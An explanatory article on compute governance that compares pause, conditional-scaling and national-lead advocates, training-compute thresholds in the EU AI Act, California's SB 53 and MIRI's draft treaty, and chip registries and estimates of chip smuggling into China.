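# Compute governance and its three constituencies: pause, conditional-scaling and national-lead advocates

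## Why computing power became a policy lever, and the three camps that want to use it

Compute governance is the attempt to steer artificial intelligence by monitoring or controlling the specialised chips that developers use to train and run it. "Compute" is shorthand for computing power and the hardware that supplies it. The approach relies on the hardware being big, expensive and hard to make, whereas a finished AI model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy. Governments already act on this difference. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) listed four kinds of measure in use in early 2024: subsidies for domestic chip production, public computing resources for academics, US export controls on chips bound for China, and a US order requiring companies to report their largest training runs.

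Some supporters of such measures want to halt the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Others would let it continue under safety conditions, and a third group cares most about keeping its own country ahead.

### Chips, data centres, training and inference

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Developers train a network by passing a huge quantity of text, images or other data through it, comparing its predictions with the data, and repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce the error. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions, during which the weights no longer change.

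Both jobs consist mostly of simple arithmetic in enormous volume, so a chip that does many sums at once finishes sooner. Graphics processing units, or GPUs, which manufacturers first built to draw images on screens, turned out to suit the work, and researchers' switch to them around 2010–2012 opened the present era of AI. The unit of account is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A training run has a size in FLOP, and a chip or a cluster of chips has a speed in FLOP per second. Speed multiplied by time gives size. A cluster that performs 10²⁰ operations a second needs a million seconds, a little under twelve days, to get through 10²⁶. (Real clusters run below their rated speed, so the true time is longer.)

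A large training run uses thousands of chips that must keep exchanging intermediate results, so developers usually put them in one data centre with fast links between them. Few AI developers own such a data centre. Outside China, most rent capacity in a market that Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate. A government that wants to act on compute can therefore approach the firm that sells the chips, the firm that houses them or the firm that uses them.

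One training run takes far more compute than one answer to a user, but there are so many answers that inference already consumed most AI compute when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Amazon's cloud division had put inference at 90% of its workload. Compute governance still targets training, mainly because a single copy of a model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, while a developer using tens of thousands of chips for one training run is much easier to find. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that most industries have rules on how their products are used, but argue that such rules would not be enough for AI. Once a model's weights have been leaked or stolen, no authority can find every copy, and even a small deployment can do disproportionate damage, for example by helping to design a pathogen.

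### Necessary, detectable, excludable, quantifiable

Compute is worth governing because frontier AI requires it, and governing it is feasible because authorities can detect, withhold and count it. The other ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and skilled people) are much harder to detect, withhold or count.

The case that compute is necessary is statistical. Researchers have measured scaling laws, which relate a model's error on its training task to its size, its data and its training compute. The error falls along a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts it by roughly the same fraction. Developers have responded by spending more on compute. On the figures that Sastry and colleagues use, the compute behind notable models doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. Cheaper chips explain little of this growth, because compute per dollar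 doubled only every two to two and a half years, or by a factor of between 37 and 90 over the same period. The rest of the growth came from larger budgets and larger clusters.

Large amounts of compute are necessary only at the frontier, though. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) notes that AlphaFold 2, which beat human experts at predicting the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed. Better algorithms also keep lowering the compute that any given skill requires. Heim and colleagues reply that the biggest users of compute will still produce the best models, as long as scaling keeps improving them. That should reassure people who care about who is ahead, but it is much less reassuring to those who fear a fixed level of capability, because smaller and smaller clusters will be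 able to reach that level over time.

AI compute is detectable because it takes up space and draws a great deal of electricity. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a large one in early 2024, needs more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Such sites require permits and grid connections, and most are visible in satellite images. But an image alone cannot show whether a building is used for AI, because most large data centres hold general-purpose machines. An owner who wanted secrecy could also build underground at extra cost. Outsiders need the operator's help to learn what the chips are doing, and operators can tell a fair amount without reading a customer's data. Heim and colleagues note that a cluster that serves users has constant internet traffic, while a training cluster typically reads from data stored on site.

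Computing power is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, most simply by disconnecting it. Two customers also cannot use the same computing power at the same time. Algorithms lose both features once they are published. The US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm, but it is easier for customs officers to stop a shipment of servers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, notes that excludability also makes compute contested, because some countries already enforce export controls on key hardware.

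Compute is quantifiable because chips have a known speed, memory and bandwidth. An inspector can add up a site's capacity and work out the largest training run it could finish in a given time. Talent cannot be added up this way. But compute is only an input to training, and scaling laws predict error on the training task far better than they predict any particular skill. A FLOP total is therefore a rough guide to what a model can do and a rougher one to whether it is dangerous.

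### The supply chain

All of this is easier because few firms can make AI chips. At each important step in the supply chain, one company or a handful holds most of the market.

In chip design, the first step, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, according to figures collected by Sastry and colleagues. Google and Amazon are now expanding production of their own chips, according to *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

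Nvidia and its competitors usually rely on TSMC in Taiwan to make their chips. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC 72.5% of all contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC. Focus Taiwan, citing TrendForce, reported that TSMC's share was 64.4% in 2024 and 69.9% in 2025. These figures cover all chips made to order, including those in televisions and laptops, so they understate TSMC's position in AI. The UN Scientific Advisory Board puts its share of the most advanced AI chips at about 90%. The figures also overstate SMIC's position in AI, because its recent growth came largely from consumer electronics and the lesser components around AI processors. TSMC's most advanced established lines are fully booked, so a buyer it turns away has few alternatives.

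TSMC in turn depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light of very short wavelength to print the finest patterns on a chip. The technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Some analysts think chipmakers could produce high-end chips without it, but considerably less efficiently. ASML (2026) reported net sales of €32.7 billion for 2025 and sold 300 new lithography systems of all types, down from 380 in 2024. According to heise online's *Lithography systems*, ASML cannot expand quickly because it relies on suppliers such as Zeiss and Trumpf.

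A scheme to track or limit AI chips could begin with the cooperation of very few companies. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands, all on one side of the rivalry with China, which suits a US government that wants to withhold chips. Their location both helps and hinders people who want a worldwide agreement, because China has a strong reason to build a supply that foreigners neither see nor control. That supply is small at present. Anthropic cites an analysis estimating that Huawei's output of total computing power equals 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

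### The three camps

Sastry and colleagues argued that compute can help governments monitor AI development, influence who gets to build what, and enforce rules. They left open what purpose those powers should serve, and disagreed among themselves about which of their own illustrative policies were desirable. The three camps disagree about what that purpose should be.

**Pause advocates** want an international agreement to stop frontier development until developers can show that it is safe. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) demands a treaty against training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. It counts a model as more powerful if it has over 10¹² parameters, if it took over 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or if its makers can expect it to outperform GPT-4. The group acknowledges that the safety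 problem may have no solution, in which case it would never lift the ban.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that has worked on the dangers of advanced AI for two decades, has the same goal. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on work with his MIRI colleagues, proposed an international body to monitor AI development and enforce bans on large-scale training. A less drastic option is to build the means to stop AI research but use them only if needed. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of a book by MIRI's leaders, advises against this on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer before it is too late.

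This camp wants to use compute to verify a halt, with evidence good enough to convince governments that distrust one another that nobody is carrying out a forbidden training run. PauseAI's proposed methods include chip tracking, energy monitoring, and inspections of data centres and chip factories. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI, goes further and proposes limits inside the hardware, so that dangerous development becomes "not only illegal but logistically and technically infeasible". It argues for a compute limit over a safety test because tests for dangerous capabilities miss the dangers that nobody thought to test for.

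Falling training costs are a bigger problem for this camp than for the others. PauseAI expects that training a potentially superintelligent model may one day cost a few thousand dollars, perhaps on consumer hardware, and it suggests that governments consider limits on publishing training algorithms and on improving chips. Those measures would demand far more than counting GPUs. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a forum post introducing a paper on verification, frames the problem as finding the breakdown point, the size below which a training run is too small for any government to police.

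**Conditional-scaling advocates** want development to continue only while set safety conditions hold. The best-known example is the responsible scaling policy, which Anthropic introduced in 2023 and other developers followed with frameworks of their own. In its original form, it was a company's published promise that if tests showed a model could, say, give real help to someone building a biological weapon, the company would put stated safeguards in place before releasing it or training a stronger one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since said that with fixed lists of requirements like these, items that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance effort while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. Because these policies are voluntary, a company can correct them as it learns, but it can also weaken them whenever they become inconvenient.

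Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that in 2023 and 2024 too little was known about the form AI's risks would take to write well-targeted, detailed rules, but that this has changed. It proposes a law requiring a qualified third party to test every model above a compute threshold for risks in cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model that presents unacceptable risks, much as aviation authorities can ground an aircraft. For the conditional-scaling camp, compute determines which models must be tested, and the test results determine whether the government can block them.

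The veto in Amodei's proposal applies to deployment, so a model that failed its tests would already exist, on servers from which someone might steal it, and its developer might already be using it internally. Pause advocates object to this, and some conditional plans partly address their objection. *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a treaty under which an international network of AI safety institutes would conduct audits above a compute threshold and could pause development itself if the risks were unacceptable.

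**National-lead advocates** want their country or alliance to stay ahead of rivals in AI, which in the relevant texts means keeping the United States and other democracies ahead of China. They want to keep chips, and the machines that make them, out of the rival's hands, a policy the US government adopted in October 2022. Anthropic's May 2026 paper gives the fullest version of the argument from a company that also worries about safety. Anthropic warns that an authoritarian government with the best AI could automate repression and gain a military advantage, and that a close race would push companies to release models without prudent checks. It hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It focuses on chips because it believes Chinese laboratories have the talent but lack the compute. It also argues that a hardware advantage compounds, since more compute allows more experiments, which yield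 better algorithms.

Anthropic competes with those laboratories and has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but it can cite Chinese AI executives who name the shortage of chips as a chief constraint. Yet Chinese models trail American ones by an estimated several months, a small gap given the large difference in hardware. Anthropic attributes this to smuggled chips, rented data centres abroad and distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a better one. A sceptic could take the same gap as a sign that compute matters less than the field supposes.

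### One policy or three

One person can hold two of these positions, as Amodei does. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for compute-triggered tests for public safety, and also asks democracies to share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", on the grounds that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great and that safe AI is possible. But it also argues that developers need to slow down, proposes speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and repeats his earlier call for the United States to coordinate with China on safety while maintaining export controls. He connects the two positions by reasoning that a comfortable lead lets a country be careful. He also writes that his company would stop if it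 came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so part of his disagreement with the pause camp is about evidence.

Pause advocates also borrow from the national-lead camp. Al Ramiah and colleagues include export controls among the tools of a global halt, but theirs would serve limits that apply to every country, whereas the current controls target particular rivals. A government that cannot buy chips has little reason to admit inspectors on behalf of the countries that refuse to sell them, and the halt that PauseAI and MIRI want cannot be verified without inspection in China. This conflict affects conditional scaling less, since a country can begin testing its own companies' models without anyone else's consent.

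The three camps could still use many of the same tools. A registry of chips could help an inspector confirm a halt, a regulator find the developers who owe it a test report, or a customs service trace a smuggled server. Members of all three camps could back the same bill to create one and expect different things from it. The political scientist Peter Haas treated a common policy enterprise as one mark of an epistemic community, his term for a network of experts bound by shared values and beliefs. It is far from obvious that support for the same registry would qualify, and whether compute governance is one policy or three that need the same chips remains an open question.

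## Thresholds on training compute: reporting line, test trigger or ceiling

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Compute governance has most often entered AI safety laws in this form. A reporting line requires a developer to tell a regulator or the public about a model, a test trigger requires the developer to have the model examined, and a ceiling forbids the training run. The three constituencies could all count operations in the same way, but they favor different rules. Conditional-scaling advocates mostly want triggers and pause advocates want ceilings, while national-lead advocates have little reason to object to a reporting line as long as it does not slow their own companies.

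### Counting a training run

The size of a training run is the product of four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of their rated speed that chips achieve during a training run. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. Nvidia's H100, the usual yardstick in this field, is rated at 989 trillion (about 10¹⁵) operations a second on 16-bit numbers, according to MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

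A cluster of 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, performs 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at 40% utilisation. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 145 days, and one of 10²⁴ operations takes about 35 hours.

If a law required safety tests for any model above 10²⁶ FLOP, the owner of this cluster would train for almost five months before reaching the line and could work out the date in advance, so evaluators would have time to prepare. If a treaty instead banned runs above 10²⁴, the same cluster would be in breach on its second day, and an inspector who visited once a week could arrive after the run had finished. A ceiling at that level only works if someone approves runs before they start and monitors the chips continuously. For a trigger at 10²⁶, a letter from the company notifying the regulator could be enough, at least among honest companies.

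A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would also affect far more people than one of 10²⁶. A developer training for 145 days needs 20,000 chips to reach 10²⁶ FLOP but only 200 to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so 200 would cost roughly $6 million and 20,000 more than $600 million.

The formula gives an inexact count. An inspector can check the number of chips and their rated speed, but only the operator knows the utilisation. At 30% utilisation instead of 40%, the same chips would perform 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same 145 days and stay under the threshold. The count also depends on number format, because a chip performs about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Scher and colleagues would count a run in both raw operations and 16-bit equivalents and use the higher figure. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the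 EU's AI Act let developers estimate compute from either their hardware or the model's architecture.

### What current laws attach to the number

Regulators apply two compute thresholds under the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The European Commission treats a model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP as "general-purpose" if it can generate language, or images from text. This classification brings basic duties such as complying with copyright law. A comparison by the law firm Orrick, *EU Commission* (2025), shows that the Commission's consultation paper had suggested 10²².

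The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and classes it as posing systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to reach it, and must supply its compute estimate and method, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* (2025) reports. It must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A provider can contest the classification by arguing from the model's capabilities that it poses no such risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The threshold puts the burden of proof on the provider but does not require it to stop training.

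The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models. Only a handful of companies were developing such models at the time, and a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost an estimated tens of millions of euros. The example cluster would finish such a run in two weeks.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anyone who has trained one, or has begun to, must publish a short transparency report on release and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate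 authority within 24 hours. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. SB 53 does not require them to use outside evaluators before a release, and it does not let the state block a release because of a bad result.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar. Amodei describes all three as transparency laws, meant to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents, and writes that Anthropic supported them.

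The US federal government had a reporting rule before any of these states. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required reports from developers training models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and from firms hosting clusters with very fast networking that could exceed 10²⁰ operations a second. Ansari (2026) says in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the order showed officials can administer such a scheme. That is generous, because the rule lasted only fifteen months before President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and Ansari concedes that nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if a company had a reason to cheat. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would also have started at 10²⁶ FLOP.

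Each of these thresholds triggers a duty, and none caps training compute. That fits the pattern in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS. It found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice had passed.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) sets a compute threshold for the testing law that Amodei called for. The law would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Each company would have to test its models for the four risks on Amodei's list and publish a risk report at least every six months. It would also have to engage an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted report, have access to the company's most capable models, and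 publish a review.

Anthropic's proposal is looser than Amodei's comparison with aircraft certification suggests. Its evaluator examines a company at intervals, so a new model could reach customers before any outsider had tested it. Governments could ban a company from releasing further models until it corrects a violation, but this is one of several options, which include fines, and Anthropic suggests that governments could begin with something lighter. Still, crossing the compute threshold would bring in an outside examiner, whereas it currently leads to paperwork.

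### Ceilings and the margin they need

MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, has the best-developed ceiling. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to submit its code and data, obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10²² would not need permission.

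Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but they limit training compute instead because a ceiling has to take effect before training, when nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities. They chose 10²⁴ because they expect models trained with that much compute to be safe with current algorithms, and because it leaves a buffer in case the algorithms improve.

The buffer puts the proposed ban below the training compute of many existing models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by the middle of that year developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. The treaty would outlaw training more models that large. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of capital ships, as a precedent for setting a limit below what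 states already have. They also concede that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI, which is reason enough for most national-lead advocates to reject it.

A test trigger has to be set at a different level from a ceiling. The tests need a model that is at least partly trained, so developers must be allowed to cross the threshold. If the regulator sets the trigger too low, a harmless model goes through unnecessary tests, and the regulator can raise the figure the following year. If diplomats set a ceiling too high, a developer may build the dangerous system, and lowering the figure afterwards would not undo that. A careful negotiator therefore puts the ceiling well below the suspected danger. A careful regulator would not put a test trigger that low, because evaluators would spend their time on dozens of models that nobody is worried about.

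For this reason most complete proposals have at least two lines. *Taking control (2023)* already had a "danger threshold", above which a regulator would supervise development, and a "moratorium threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP, above which development would be illegal. Proposed thresholds vary widely. *International Agreements on AI Safety (2025)* lists 10²¹ from Miotti and Wasil, 10²³ from Bilge, and 10²⁴ from Trager and colleagues.

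Some proposed bans have far higher thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists two plans, one by Miotti and colleagues and one by Anthony Aguirre, that require a licence above 10²⁵ FLOP and forbid training only above 10²⁷. Both plans also limit processing speed. Miotti and colleagues would allow 10¹⁹ operations a second, so a run would need more than three years to reach the 10²⁷ threshold. It would need about four months under Aguirre's limit, which is ten times higher.

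The table places the main lines on the example cluster of 20,000 chips.

| Training compute | Time on the example cluster | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 21 minutes | Scher and colleagues: approval and monitoring |
| 10²³ FLOP | 3.5 hours | EU: model counts as general-purpose |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 35 hours | Scher and colleagues: ban |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 14 days | EU: presumption of systemic risk; Anthropic: outside evaluation of large developers; PauseAI: ban |
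| 10²⁶ FLOP | 145 days | California: transparency and incident reports |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 4 years | Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre: ban |

At 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU requires a notice, Anthropic would bring in an evaluator and PauseAI would end the run.

### Two lines that drift apart

Even if the camps agreed on one threshold today, they would soon want to move it in different directions. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train now would take about 10²⁵ in two years and 10²⁴ in a little over four. On the example cluster, the 145-day run would shrink to 16 days and then to a day and a half.

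The estimate is an average over past progress and could be wrong in either direction. Sudden jumps are a particular problem for a treaty. Ho and colleagues attribute a saving of 7.2 times, about two years of ordinary progress, to the transformer alone, the network design behind today's language models. Scher and colleagues worry that an invention of that size could arrive without warning and leave a ceiling far too high overnight. Their draft lets the treaty's technical director change the figure at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both agree to keep it.

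If the compute used in the largest training runs keeps doubling every six months, it will grow by a factor of 16 over two years, while the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of 9.

A law aimed at the most advanced models has to raise its threshold to keep up with them. For this reason, Erben and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, advise moving the EU's line from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. A treaty meant to prevent a particular dangerous ability has to lower its threshold every year, unless it also slows research into better algorithms, as Scher and colleagues want.

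Conditional-scaling advocates are caught between the two. They want to test models because some may be dangerous, and a threshold meant to catch dangerous models must fall as those models come to need less compute. Anthropic acknowledges that the compute needed may decline and that a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense. But a falling threshold catches more developers every year, most of them harmless. Anthropic's revenue and spending criteria keep the number small by exempting small companies regardless of what they train. A pause advocate would object that a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's.

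### What the count leaves out

Some ways of making a model more capable add little to its FLOP total. Distillation is the clearest example, because the compute used to train the stronger model counts toward that model's total instead. The EU's guidelines address one version of this by treating smaller or more efficient variants of a general-purpose model as general-purpose if the larger model met the test, according to Technology's Legal Edge. SB 53 counts the compute for the original training run and for any modifications the developer makes to an earlier model. On a plain reading, it does not count the compute used to train a rival's model if the developer only collected that model's answers.

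Reinforcement learning raises a related difficulty because it comes after the main training run. Developers score a model's attempts at a task and adjust the weights to favour the better ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concentrates on the main run but warns that international rules might later have to cover post-training and inference. SB 53 explicitly counts reinforcement learning in the total. MIRI's draft gives it a separate ceiling of 10²³ FLOP for models that predate the treaty. Anyone can download the weights of many of these models, so Scher and colleagues think it is too late to stop people from using them but still possible to prevent large modifications.

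The EU is far more permissive than MIRI towards people who modify models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, someone who modifies another company's model takes on the provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, some thirty times the amount at which MIRI would make the work illegal. The thresholds serve different purposes, since the EU's determines which company has the provider's duties, while MIRI's is meant to prevent dangerous models from being built.

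Compute used at inference does not count toward a training threshold. OpenAI's o-series, which began in 2024, produces better answers by working on a question for longer, so two models with the same training total can perform very differently depending on how much compute their users pay for. Scher and colleagues see this as an early sign that training compute may not remain a good proxy. They propose stopping early enough that no existing model is dangerous however long it runs, rather than limiting inference, which they say would require more invasive controls. That argument for a low ceiling gets weaker as developers release stronger models.

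A developer can come close to the best models of the day without meeting any of the duties attached to the highest compute thresholds. Scher and colleagues count DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B as near the frontier in 2025, though they took only about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP respectively. Both figures are below the EU's systemic-risk threshold and at most a twentieth of California's. This does not make the models dangerous, but California's legislators acknowledged in the findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need another law. SB 53 also covers only models with broad training data and general use, so a specialised model, such as one for biology, is exempt at any size.

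### The defence of a cheap first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler answered many of these complaints in advance. They argued that regulators should use compute as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, but should not rely on it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. A crude filter is acceptable if it takes little effort to apply and a better assessment follows.

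Training compute works well as a threshold. Developers know roughly how much they will use before training begins because large runs take a lot of planning, a point the law firm Pinsent Masons finds in the AI Act's recitals. Capabilities can't be tested that early. Most developers can also easily tell that they are far below the threshold and don't need to do anything.

The defence excuses false alarms much better than missed models. The developer of a harmless model above the line can argue its case, as the EU allows, but a dangerous model below the line never gets a closer look. Regulators therefore need another way to identify dangerous models below the line, and only some have one.

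Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk whatever its training compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria, listed in the law firm's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set and the training compute. The Commission can also amend the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold to reflect better algorithms or hardware, but it does not adjust automatically.

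SB 53's definition of a frontier model has no equivalent. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how simple that judgement is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Those criteria favour a compute count, and it will be hard to find a measure of danger that meets them equally well.

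At least one bill in Congress does not use training compute to decide which models it covers. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would give the federal government access to frontier models for testing and would define them by what they can do, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. This definition would cover capable models trained with too little compute to reach a threshold, but someone would have to test a model to find out whether the law requires testing it.

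None of this helps a ceiling much. MIRI's draft lets the treaty's technical body exempt activities it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, but for general models the FLOP count alone decides whether training is allowed, so an inaccurate count matters much more. Ansari finds that neither the EU nor the US has had an independent technical means of checking reported compute. A transparency law can work without one, since a company that understates its total mostly avoids some paperwork and risks a penalty. But a government that wanted to cheat on a treaty with its rivals would do so by understating its total.

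Two hundred chips can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 145 days, and that is far too few for satellites to pick out. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellite images reliably reveal sites of about 10,000 H100s or more, while 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with cooling equipment like that of an ordinary commercial building. Scher and colleagues would therefore require every cluster larger than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility. Even on favourable assumptions, 16 H100s need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

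## Registering chips and checking where they are

A 16-chip limit is hard to enforce if nobody knows who has the chips, and two instruments could provide that information. A chip registry records the owner and location of each AI chip. Location verification checks that a chip is in the country or facility where its owner says it is. Both are needed, because an inspector without a registry can count the chips in a building but cannot tell how many should be there, and a registry without checks relies on owners' claims.

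### From the factory to the data centre

Most AI chips start as one of several dozen identical rectangles, called dies, on a silicon wafer at TSMC. After testing, the die is packaged with stacks of high-speed memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. A server maker builds the finished chips into servers, often eight to a machine, and sells the servers directly or through distributors to cloud companies and other buyers, who install them in data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking every new AI chip through all of these steps and, by default, refusing transfers outside the monitored system.

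A chip's record would naturally begin at the end of packaging, when the chip is a working product with its own identity. The registry would also need a count of failed dies, since a factory could otherwise write off good chips as defective and sell them unrecorded. Each later sale would add an entry, and a regulator who collects reports from both buyer and seller could look for mismatches. Further entries would record the data centre where the owner installed the chip and, years later, the chip's destruction.

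A printed serial number is a poor way to identify a chip. In a smuggling operation that federal investigators in Texas broke up in 2025, smugglers allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels on shipments with a fake company's name, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). Modern AI chips carry a secret cryptographic key. A chip can use it to sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature came from that chip. A registry of these public keys could identify a chip whatever the label on its box.

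Seven of the eight treaty and verification proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry of chip locations. The eighth, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, tracks chip production instead. The House Rules Committee's July draft of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) is narrower, covering only AI chips that leave the United States. It would allow the Secretary of Commerce to keep a record of each chip's location and current end-user, and to require exporters to supply this information.

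### How many chips go missing

The bill is meant to stop smuggling. The best public estimate of the scale of smuggling comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of China's AI compute. The 90% confidence interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s.

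Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. It first counted the chips that had reportedly left the legal supply chain, according to indictments and press investigations, and found nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It scaled this total up for undetected cases, guessing that about a quarter come to light, and down for allegations that may be false or chips that never reached China. The result was about 530,000. It then multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year, which gave about 700,000.

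The two figures are close, but they rest partly on the same press reports. Earlier estimates are lower and have equally wide ranges. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, and the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents in all. These estimates are not independent either, because ChinaTalk built on the think tank's figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method. The biggest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI says the evidence cannot distinguish a detection rate of 10% from one of 80%.

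Two cases account for almost 90% of the chips in Epoch AI's list. In one, US prosecutors allege that people at Supermicro, a Californian server maker, sold servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company that was sending them on to China. The other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites. When Nvidia catalogued the servers at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the other 50,000 reached China. US authorities have opened a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, which says it complies with export law.

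Megaspeed's missing chips came to light through a comparison of what the company bought with what it could show, a check that a registry would make routine. In October 2026, Nvidia called the known diversion insignificant compared with the capacity China already has, Infobae reported. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, which put the publicly alleged cases alone at about a quarter of the compute that China bought legally or made itself. Courts have yet to rule on most of those cases.

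### Inspections, company promises and pings

The July 2025 draft would require exporters, starting a year after the law passed, to secure their AI chips with a "chip security mechanism" that verifies the chips' location. Exporters would also have to tell the Commerce Department promptly if they received credible information that a chip had moved, gone to a different user or been tampered with. The draft names three mechanisms and lets the Secretary accept others. Press accounts from November 2026, including Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), describe the same three.

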